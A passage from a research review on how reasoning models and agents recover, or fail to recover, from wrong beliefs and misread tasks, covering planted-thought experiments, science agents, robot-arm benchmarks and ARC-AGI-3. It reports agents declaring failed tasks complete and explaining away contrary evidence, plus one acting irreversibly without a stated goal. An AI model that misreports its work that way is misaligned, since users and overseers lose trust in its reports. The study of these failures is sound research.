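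Larger models were sometimes worse at recovering here, although they are usually better at it. When the researchers planted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. This drop in performance as models grow, called inverse scaling, appeared in three model families and faded as the planted thoughts got longer. The larger models were more likely to continue the planted line of thought, which looks like imitation of the context.

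Telling the models that their earlier thoughts might contain mistakes and that they should reevaluate them whenever they could made almost no difference, changing accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the planted thought with "But wait, let me think again" worked better, adding 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy on those two kinds. The phrase has the advantage of coming immediately before the text the model writes next. It also interrupts a thought that had already given a final answer.

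### One bad step among good ones

von Recum and colleagues consider this experiment unrealistic and closer to an attack, because none of the planted reasoning is the model's own. They started from chains of thought in which nine open reasoning models had solved a problem correctly. They cut each chain at one of five points, changed or added a step there, and let the model continue eight times. In most conditions, nearly every problem still came out right in at least five of the eight continuations, although edits near the beginning did more damage.

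In one case, researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine into a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning, and the model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." When they inserted the opening of a chain of thought about bias in machine learning, the model briefly followed the new subject, then noted that its problem was about a two-digit number.

The two studies are compatible because the models had different means of recovering. In the later study, the reasoning before the edit was about the right problem, and the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, everything the model had apparently thought so far was about the wrong problem, so only the user's question could reveal the mistake. An agent that misreads its task at the start is in the same position as the models in that experiment.

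Doubt seems to be part of how models recover. After most edits, the models wrote more sentences questioning the earlier reasoning, and they wrote slightly more of them in attempts that succeeded. But the share of doubtful sentences fell from 15.3% to 7.6% when another model's paraphrase made the reasoning more assertive while keeping its content. This edit also lowered accuracy most consistently. A harness that summarises an agent's reasoning might do similar harm, although von Recum and colleagues didn't test that.

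### Backtracking without words

Some models can revise an answer before they write anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. After each of 30 passes, they measured the probability it gave each of four possible answers.

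One question says that starfish aren't fish, despite their name, and asks what they are. The model first spread its probability over all four options, then settled on "fish", and finally switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes, and a different answer later led for at least three and won. This happened in 32% of cases on their 260 questions. In 72% of the backtracking cases, the model abandoned the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. By chance, this would happen about a third of the time, since there were three wrong answers.

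The new answer was correct in only 52% of reversals. Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking and conclude that revising made the model more accurate. But the model may have backtracked on different kinds of question, so the comparison doesn't show that revising caused the difference. Their breakdown of abandoned answers also covers only wrong ones, so it doesn't show how often the model gave up a right answer.

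This is a single small model choosing among four options, which is very different from an agent interpreting a request. Still, it started with the answer that looked most familiar and often moved away from it, with no earlier written text to repeat or justify. The same change may be harder for a model that writes its reasoning down, once "fish" is in its context.

### Planted errors and a model's own

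Models may recover more easily from a planted error than from one they made themselves. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of three R1-Distill models on school word problems. In 55 to 78% of cases, the model carried the mistake through to the end of its reasoning, then gave the right final answer without mentioning the mistake.

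The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues put the rate at 1.9% or less, but that is a share of all answers, most of which had no mistake. Of the chains of thought that ended in a wrong conclusion, 7 to 11% led to a right final answer. This is still far below the rate for planted errors. Some of the gap comes from the choice of problems, because planted errors are usually in problems the model can solve, while its own errors are usually in problems it can't.

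Tsui's test shows the same limit. When he moved errors that models had actually made into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% blind spot therefore measures how much position matters for errors the model can recognize. It doesn't estimate how many everyday mistakes a model could fix by rechecking its work.

Models may also treat inserted text differently because it isn't what they would have written. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat models' uncertainty about each next token, measured as entropy, was three to four times lower when they were continuing their own text than when they were continuing text from elsewhere. A model may therefore respond more cautiously to an inserted mistake than to its own.

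The leading models of late 2026 remain largely untested. Planting a thought requires access to a model's reasoning, which companies usually withhold, so Yang and colleagues couldn't test o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The closest evidence is about preferences rather than errors. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes recognised inserted text as not its own, and often returned to its usual answer without saying so.

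Work on natural errors suggests that models have some information about their mistakes that they don't use. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity. Given one correct and one faulty chain of thought, it picked out the correct one about 95% of the time. The models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when they were wrong and 4.87 when they were right. The classifier may partly be detecting hard questions, since it did fairly well when it saw only the first step of the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues couldn't use the signal to repair the errors.

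Models have trouble both noticing a wrong turn and recovering from it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (November 2026) studied four older open models and concludes that they fail mainly because they don't monitor their reasoning as they write it. When the researchers inserted expressions of doubt, the models did turn away from wrong paths. But even when shown where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

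## Agents that meet contrary evidence while working

A model that reasons without tools can find a mistake only by rereading the text already in its context. An agent with tools also gets new evidence as it works, such as a failed test, an unexpected instrument reading, or a robot arm that stops short of its target. No user points out the mistake, so the agent has to infer it from the result.

An agent may hold a wrong belief about the world or misread its goal. A second measurement can expose a false belief, such as a wrong melting point, but accurate observations won't reveal a misread goal, as with the agent that put a red block in a red bowl. Most experiments on working agents concern beliefs about the world, so they apply to a wrong task framing only by analogy.

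### Evidence that agents collect but don't use

An agent can reach a correct answer without using its evidence. The 2026 ICML paper *Position* describes coding agents that tried to rediscover a known result in a particle-physics simulation. In 8 of 28 episodes, they used incorrect reasoning to reach results that looked right.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) therefore examined agents' reasoning as well as their answers. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple harnesses, with more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific settings. Some settings, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope, mostly require the agent to follow a procedure. Others require it to form and test hypotheses, for example by adding reagents to a solution to find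 out which metal ions it contains.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a sample of the trajectories into diagrams. Claude first labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment or commitment. It then drew arrows between the steps, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicts. Evidence counts as ignored if no arrow leads from it to a later hypothesis or judgment. A revision counts as driven by refutation if contrary evidence leads the agent to a new hypothesis.

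Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the trajectories and revised in response to refutation in 26%. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the sample contained 619 tasks, and the 68% includes every task in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. A longer run therefore gives an agent more chances to be included. Under the coding rules, every tool output counts as evidence, even a routine message that needs no response. This may be why the rate was higher in procedural tasks (82%) than in tasks that required hypotheses (60%).

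The 26% is also a share of all the trajectories, including any in which the agent never met a refutation, so it doesn't measure how often agents changed their minds when they should have. It also doesn't establish whether the changes were justified. Testing that requires withdrawing or reversing the evidence. The breakdown by model is more informative.

| Share of trajectories in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
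|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

More of Claude's trajectories contained a revised hypothesis than an unresolved contradiction, although one trajectory can contain both. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that an agent with clear contrary evidence "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". But these figures suggest that agents more often failed to notice that the evidence bore on the hypothesis. The revision rates need checking, because the paper's appendix gives 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o in its text but 41% and 21% in its table.

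The diagrams also omit changes of belief that an agent doesn't mention. In one run, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file, and the simulation failed. Ríos-García and colleagues present this as a run in which the agent never revised a belief, but a later script used a file inside the folder, so the agent had apparently corrected the mistake without saying so. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), which proposes a protocol that makes agents record their hypotheses, found that a planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs, though that agent may also have changed its beliefs without recording it.

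Three experts reviewed Claude's labels on 25 trajectories and agreed with 95.7% of the labels. Their agreement is weaker support for the labels than if they had labelled the trajectories from scratch and reached the same result.

### Contradictions that agents explain away

Some agents notice evidence that contradicts a belief and still keep the belief. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra, which contain signals from the molecule's hydrogen atoms. It proposed an isopropyl ester, which has two identical methyl groups of three hydrogens each, and used a tool to simulate that structure's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogens where the real sample had a signal from three. Claude wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It made one more tool call, then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, because simulations "can have errors".

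That excuse doesn't apply here, because a simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place but takes the number of hydrogens directly from the proposed structure. Claude's own list of key evidence also included a signal split into four lines, which fits a hydrogen next to one methyl group. A hydrogen next to two would normally give seven. Claude had noticed the problem and stated the right conclusion, but it still didn't abandon the hypothesis. It may have had nothing better to submit, since it never proposed a replacement.

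Wang and colleagues found a similar case in their 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. An agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

Newer models do this too. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models control a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, each with three versions. The instructions state the goal, but every task contains a trap, a hidden fact that makes the usual method fail. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on the first attempt in 50.0% of the 120 versions and within three attempts in 86.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind, at 47.5% and 82.5%.

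In one task, the agent has to put two red cubes in a red box and two blue cubes in a blue box, but an almost invisible lid covers the blue box. Opus 5.5 left both blue cubes on the lid and declared the task complete. Xie and colleagues then gave a fresh copy of Opus the record of this attempt and told it only that the attempt had failed. The copy tried to lower a blue cube to a height of 4.5 cm, but the arm stopped at 6.1 cm. It decided that the cube had caught on the front wall of the box, moved it inwards and tried again. The arm stopped at 6.1 cm again. The copy let go of the cube and concluded that the cube was on the floor of the box.

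No agent removed the lid in the main experiment's 36 attempts across four models. On this task and another where failure is hard to see, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it as normal. Agents looked at the scene after releasing the last object in only 14% of the false claims.

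Extra checking alone was not enough for Opus to succeed reliably. When Xie and colleagues told it to verify every condition of the goal, its success rate rose from 0% to 13%, but when they told it the hidden cause, the rate reached 88%. Opus had noticed that the arm stopped early but hadn't realised that this was evidence against its belief that the box was open. To notice an error, an agent therefore has to both notice an odd result and work out which of its beliefs the result contradicts.

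### From "it failed" to the hidden cause

To measure how much this diagnosis matters, Xie and colleagues took failed first attempts from eight tasks that depended on hidden shapes or physical properties. They gave fresh agents the record of each failure and one chance to retry. Some agents were told only that the attempt had failed. Others were told progressively more, starting with how far the result was from the goal, then the hidden cause, and finally a repair that works. In the lid task, the hidden cause was that a cube released over the box stops on the lid.

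| Most detailed feedback given | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Size of the error | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| A repair that works | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Once Opus knew the cause, it could nearly always work out and carry out the repair. For instance, an agent that told itself to test the box with an empty gripper found the obstruction and slid the lid onto the table. Sonnet 5.5 also did better when it knew the cause, but it was clumsier, holding the object on its first grasp 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus.

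The samples are small, with between 14 and 18 failures per model and two retries of each. Xie and colleagues suggest that Opus did worse with an explicit repair because it followed the instructions too rigidly, but the drop from 28 successes out of 30 to 25 could easily be chance. The rise from 13 to 28 when Opus learned the cause is much less likely to be chance.

This result fits the explanation that agents persist because they don't recognise their error. A bare report of failure is weak evidence against any particular belief. An attempt to pick up a card can fail because the gripper slipped or because the card is heavier at one end, and an agent that often slips is right to suspect a slip first. But it should suspect another cause more strongly when the same failure recurs, and the agents didn't always do so.

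In one task, a card tips off a shelf if the robot slides it out by its weighted end. After the card fell, GPT-6 Astra and Opus slid it out by the same end in 10 of 11 retries. In another task, one of four boxes is an empty carton that collapses under load. After a collapse, the next attempt ended in another collapse 15 of 17 times. Both failures were easy to see, so poor vision can't be the whole problem. Agents usually changed the speed or position of a movement but kept the choice that had caused the failure.

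Gumaan's small models repeated failed tool calls word for word, whereas the robot agents wrote new commands and kept the old assumption.

### Work that comes undone

An agent may also have to redo a step it had finished. For example, a robot that closes a lid can knock blocks off the marks where it placed them earlier. Opus 5.5 undid at least one completed step in 36% of its attempts at the 13 tasks that recorded such steps. GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 did so in about half of theirs. Agents restored everything they had undone in only 10% to 32% of the affected attempts, depending on the model.

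The agents seldom rechecked a step once they had ticked it off in their plans, so many probably failed to rebuild it because they didn't know it had been undone. These agents hadn't changed their minds about anything, but an agent that revises its task framing also has to find out which finished work is no longer right.

An agent can change its next action without changing the belief behind it, as happened in the multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues sampled. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. One system had a coordinating agent that detected loops and made a new plan, but the new plans typically kept the mistaken belief, and the agents ended up in another version of the same loop.

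### How much the model and the harness matter

Ríos-García and colleagues measured each model's reasoning ability with separate quiz questions, then estimated how much that ability and other factors explained success on the main tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the type and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for only 1.5%.

These figures measure success, not how well agents revised their beliefs. The two harnesses were also very similar. Both kept the history in one growing list, and they differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls. The reasoning diagrams came from only one harness. The study therefore doesn't show that harnesses in general make little difference to revision.

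On the robot tasks, moving Sonnet 5.5 between three general-purpose harnesses made little difference, with success within three attempts ranging from 49.2% to 54.2%. But adding five written rules to GPT-6.1 Sol's instructions raised its success within three attempts from 75.0% to 90.0%. The rules require the agent to test its assumptions before doing anything irreversible, recheck every finished step, and change a named decisive choice after a failure. The agent also restored 60% of the work that had come undone, up from 25%. Xie and colleagues wrote the rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

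The effect of an agent's own history also seems to depend on how the harness presents it. Ríos-García and colleagues gave new agents all but the last step or two of a failed run, as if the work were their own. In two settings that required hypotheses, success fell to 12% or less on tasks that agents otherwise solved 20% to 80% of the time. The researchers attribute this to agents anchoring on the earlier reasoning. But they also replayed the earlier tool calls, which may have used up some of the limited sample in the chemistry tasks.

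The robot agents did better when they kept their history. Opus 5.5 failed its first attempt on 57 task versions, which were then reset to the original scene. With its full history, it solved 36 of them in two more attempts. Fresh agents given only the earlier images, robot readings and verdicts solved 29, and fresh agents given no record solved 14. If Opus had mainly been defending its earlier reasoning, the agents without that reasoning should have solved more.

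The difference may be that the robot agents were told their earlier attempt had failed, whereas the science agents inherited flawed reasoning that nothing marked as flawed. This would also fit the finding by Pakhomov and colleagues that a truthful note about an error helped the next model more than a cleaned-up history.

### Carrying on without a goal

All these agents had a clear statement of the goal. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested what happens without one. They took 400 moments from the middle of simulated household chores, school science experiments and online shopping, and replaced every statement of the task with "xxxx", but kept the earlier actions and current observations. They told the model in the prompt that it could act or ask the user a question.

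GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking what its task was in 81.3% of its responses in the household setting, 36.7% in the science setting and 94.6% in the shop setting. It was most likely to act when the history made the next step obvious. In the household setting, it acted 99.7% of the time in such cases, for example after carrying an object to a cupboard, but only 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or destination.

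In one shopping case, Qwen3.5-Plus had already selected grey curtains. It noted that nobody had stated the goal, then reasoned that grey must have been a requirement ("otherwise why click it?") and bought them. The inference had some basis, since the agent that made the original click did know the task. But buying something is hard to undo, and asking first would have taken little effort. The same reasoning could also reinforce a misreading, because an agent that chose grey after misunderstanding the request could later take that choice as evidence that the user wanted grey.

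The models acted even when they recognised that the goal was missing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acknowledged the missing information in 95.8% of the responses in which it took an action in the shop. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 1.4%, but it returned very little of its reasoning, so that figure may understate how often it recognised the problem.

Liu and colleagues then tried a more realistic test, removing or garbling only part of the task. In one science task, the agent had to use a red box if a temperature was above 150 °C and a green box if it was below. The damaged version had "the box" in both places. If the agent asked about the missing requirement, it received the full original task.

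With the full task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 84.0% of 150 science episodes. With the damaged task, it succeeded in 52.0% when it could ask questions and 35.3% when it couldn't. In 62 episodes, it succeeded with the full task but failed with the damaged one despite being able to ask questions, and in 59 of those it asked none. In some of these failures, it just picked a box.

Agents don't always need to ask, however. Across all five models and three settings, they asked nothing in 82.2% of the episodes with damaged tasks, but some of those tasks were still easy to understand. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked about a damaged household task, even one that mentioned a "kettle shelf", and it still succeeded in 90.0% of them, compared with 94.7% of the full versions. The science failures are more worrying because the missing colour was essential. In those episodes, agents failed to notice or act on a gap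 in the goal, a problem that comes before that of abandoning a wrong reading.

A third experiment is closer to a wrong task framing. Liu and colleagues kept the history of one task but replaced the request with one for a different task, so the original next action became a mistake. Before training, seven open models made that mistake in at most 10% of responses. After the researchers trained them on successful demonstrations, the rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and setting, reaching 55.0% for Ministral-8B in the household setting. A model can learn to predict the next action in a demonstration from the actions before it, without checking the request.

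Teaching a model to restate its task didn't prevent this. One trained version of Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Liu and colleagues had more success when they changed the training objective. For each demonstration, they compared how badly the model predicted the response under the true task and under a similar but different one:

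ρ = (prediction loss with the different task) / (prediction loss with the true task)

A higher ρ means the model's prediction depends more on the task. The new objective penalises the model whenever ρ falls below its value before training. Training with this objective raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%, and the model repeated the old action less often when the request changed.

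## Games whose goal the agent must work out

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games for testing AI. The games come without instructions on how to win, so every player has to guess what the task is and revise the guess as the game goes on. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what the shapes represent. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

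Nothing in a game changes until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The first level is a tutorial, easy enough that random moves sometimes clear it. In the game ls20, they do so about once in 355 attempts.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent takes, *a*, compared with a typical human player, *h*:

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

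A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people. Suppose a typical person needs 20 actions to clear a level. An agent that spends 20 actions on a wrong theory, drops it and clears the level in 20 more scores (20/40)², or 25%. An agent that needs 100 actions scores 4%, and the foundation stops runs at that point because the limit is five times the human figure. A low score can therefore mean that an agent revised its theory too slowly or not at all. Later levels also count for more, so clearing only the first earns very little.

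The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that some people can solve each one.

### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 misread the games

The best model at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. On 1 May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at how two newer models, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Opus 4.7 (0.18%), were failing.

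The researchers collected 160 replays, along with the models' reasoning, and wrote a correct strategy for each game. They then had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the reasoning with the strategy, looked for patterns across games and models, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three patterns but don't count how often each occurred.

In the most common failure, Opus observed something correctly but never used it to form a correct theory of the game. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus knew by step 4 that one key rotated the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply the paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan and scored zero. In cn04, it found the right way to rotate and place a shape at step 23, then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which wasn't the goal. Many of the science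 agents similarly failed to use evidence they had collected.

Models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout, and wasted its actions testing a theory based on a visual resemblance. The robot with the mismatching bowl made a similar mistake.

In the remaining pattern, a model cleared a level without understanding why, then carried its misunderstanding into the next one.

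### A lucky win in ka59

The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus 4.7 recognised this layout and cleared level 1 in 37 actions. It wrongly believed that a click teleported the character it was controlling, but level 1 was easy enough to win despite this mistake. A click probably switches control to the other character, since ARC Prize credits GPT-5.5 with noticing that the second character was "switchable".

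Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus turned its theory about clicking into a rule, "click each target to fill it", and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

Winning level 1 was weak evidence for the theory, because a player with the wrong theory could win too. Suppose a player who misunderstands the click clears the level 80% of the time, and one who understands it clears it 90% of the time. If the two theories seemed equally likely beforehand, a win should lower the probability of the wrong one only from 50% to 47%. The failures on level 2 were much stronger evidence against the theory, because clicking on the targets didn't fill them.

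The designers intend later levels to build on earlier ones, so an agent can reasonably carry a rule from one level to the next, but it was a mistake to treat the rule as confirmed. ARC Prize concludes that models need an explicit check on why they won a level before they rely on the same theory in the next.

We can't tell from the replay why the theory lasted. The software carried each of Opus's replies forward to the next turn, so Opus could have been copying the theory from its earlier replies, defending it, or failing to notice that the new failures counted against it.

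### Committing too soon or not at all

ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 was quicker to discover how a game worked over a few moves, but also more likely to settle on a false rule and act on it aggressively. GPT-5.5 considered more theories and was more likely to mention the right one, but often failed to turn it into a plan.

In ar25, a shape's movements are mirrored across an axis. Opus identified this by step 4 and cleared the first level. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect, but then suggested the game might be like Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, GPT-5.5 identified the two targets and the second character but never committed to that interpretation.

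When GPT-5.5 changed its mind, it often abandoned a correct theory. Opus made the same mistake on level 2 of ar25, where it discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then drifted into inventing rules about punching holes.

Part of the contrast may come from how ARC Prize collected the reasoning. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the researchers ran it in a separate mode that encouraged it to describe its interpretation and what it might try next. Opus wasn't prompted to do this, and a model that has to explain itself may mention more theories than it would otherwise consider.

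### GPT-6 Astra and two kinds of memory

Four months later, models could finish nearly all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

With the standard harness, only the visible notes Astra chooses to write carry over to later moves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, it condenses the older part instead of cutting it off, which is called compaction. The scores below are for different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

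| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. A model that loses its earlier reasoning may have to work out the game again at each move. With the adapter, it can reuse what it has already worked out. On the runs where the model solved the game with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

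Preserving hidden reasoning may not fully explain the gain. With effort set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Keeping more of the conversation probably helped too. Oddly, "none" beat "low" with the standard harness, possibly because a model with its hidden reasoning turned off writes its reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

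OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model. In cd82, the paint game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness kept its reasoning and used compaction.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% Sol scored with those settings to its 7.8% in the official test. That probably exaggerates the gain, because the two scores seem to come from different sets of games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives Sol's ordinary score on the easier public games as 13.33%. The 38.3% is about three times that, which matches OpenAI's title.

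The gap between harnesses persisted after Astra's first version. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

### Forgetting a right theory

Better memory could help an agent revise a wrong theory by showing it the evidence behind that theory. If its notes record only that a click teleports the character, the agent may take this as a fact, but if it can also see that it reached this conclusion after one ambiguous click, it has a reason to test it again. Better memory could also help simply by preventing the agent from losing theories that were right.

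Some evidence suggests that losing correct theories was a large part of the problem. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) listed the rules of the 25 public games and checked when players recognised each one. With the standard harness, Astra later drifted from 55 of the 221 main rules it had recognised (25%), compared with 4 of 132 (3%) with the adapter.

These rates aren't fully comparable. Astra finished all 25 games with the adapter but only 12 with the standard harness, so the standard runs include more games in which it was struggling. The adapter runs also contained less evidence of what Astra understood, so the annotators could have missed lapses in them. They could confirm that Astra had recognised a rule in only 41% of cases with the adapter, compared with 78% with the standard harness.

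Astra finished nearly every game with more of its reasoning preserved, so any tendency to defend its earlier conclusions was too weak to prevent that. A strong tendency should have made wrong theories harder to abandon when more reasoning was kept. The robot agents that did better with their full history are similar evidence. But in the sharded conversations, removing a model's earlier replies helped slightly on average. A game keeps showing the player what its actions do, so the player gets new evidence to check its earlier conclusions against at every turn.

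### What Astra's scores leave out

An agent can score 99.9% by revising its wrong theories quickly or by rarely having any. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On a level that takes a typical person 40 actions, that would be about 19. Astra would earn the same score whether it understood the level at once or spent five of those actions on a mistaken theory before dropping it.

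The replays don't answer this question, because the adapter preserves Astra's reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read. Astra's visible notes are mostly compact records of positions and plans. One reads "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's location, what it is carrying and its direction. This is useful for the next move but doesn't show which theories Astra has rejected.

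Better evidence of checking comes from a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. An agent that does this regularly will find out when its theory fails, even if it isn't looking for a mistake.

Other developers have built such checks into the harness. Zeng and colleagues have a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against everything the model has seen, and revise it when the two don't match. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the method scored about 99% on the public games, although they reran games with low scores and kept the better result. Karten's *Continual Harness* labels each memory with a confidence level, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a claim the agent has confirmed repeatedly. With such labels, the teleporting theory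 in ka59 might have stayed at 1 or 2 after the first level.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) has agents keep files of confirmed rules and of hypotheses they have ruled out, so that neither is lost when the context fills up. The system scored 75.56 on a public competition leaderboard using an open model and a single graphics processor. Frieder attributes the result to many choices working together, so we can't tell how much the files contributed.

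### People thinking aloud

Liu and colleagues also compared how people and models recover from mistakes. They paid people to play the public games while thinking aloud, and analysed 144 completed games from 64 players. They compared these with 119 completed games by models in three harnesses, including the one Zeng and colleagues built.

They counted a belief about a rule as an error only if it conflicted with the game's code and the player had accepted it, not just guessed it tentatively. For example, one person playing cn04 was convinced that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking its white endpoint was enough and took back the earlier explanation. The table also includes failed attempts to reach an intended goal and inputs that differed from what the player meant to do.

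| Kind of error | People: corrected / recorded | Models: corrected / recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about a rule | 11 / 15 (73%) | 451 / 593 (76%) |
| Failed attempt at a goal | 916 / 1,002 (91%) | 728 / 822 (89%) |
| Unintended input | 134 / 136 (99%) | 6 / 7 (86%) |

People and models corrected similar shares of their wrong beliefs, but 15 human errors are too few for a precise comparison. If we treat those errors as a random sample, the true human rate could be from about 48% to 89%. Both groups were less likely to correct a wrong belief than a failed attempt. A failed attempt is easier to see than a wrong belief, just as a slip is easier to see than a wrong framing.

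The number of wrong beliefs is harder to compare. Models had about five per game, while people had about one in every ten games. People probably weren't 50 times better at avoiding false conclusions. Liu and colleagues point out that models write their theories down in notes and code, where an annotator can check them, while people don't voice every thought.

People also tended to be vaguer than models. Half of the human runs contained a rough description of a rule, such as saying that an enemy follows the player without specifying the delay, compared with 14% of the model runs. A rough description is harder to prove wrong. People said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule and offered no explanation, compared with 29 times for models. When the goal was unclear, models named at least one possible goal in 79 of 83 cases, and people did so in 36 of 57. Models may commit to specific theories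 more readily, or they may just be more talkative.

This comparison includes only players who finished the game, which probably raises the correction rates, because it leaves out anyone whose wrong belief kept them from finishing. Even so, the annotators found no correction for 142 of the models' wrong beliefs. Some of these models may have corrected a belief without saying so. Others probably won while still misunderstanding a rule, as Opus did on the first level of ka59. The models also had harnesses that helped them remember and test theories, so a model without that help might correct fewer wrong beliefs.

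### Why revision is easier in a game

ARC Prize describes the games as deterministic and closed-ended, and cautions that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single failed prediction can refute a theory. The robot agents needed more than one failure to reject a theory, because their grippers sometimes slipped.

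An agent playing a game also finds out when it has won. An assistant that writes a memo for the wrong audience gets no such signal, and the user may not notice the mistake until the meeting. Theories are also easier to test in a game, because the player can restart a level and sometimes undo a move. If an assistant sends the memo to find out whether it has the right audience, it can't take the memo back.

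Unlike these games, requests contain words, so a user who mentions an engineering postmortem gives the assistant far more information about the goal than a grid of coloured cells would. But the wording can make the goal seem settled when it isn't. An agent that has misread a request may not realise that it guessed at the goal, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 knows from the start that it is guessing.

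## Long-running agents observed in use

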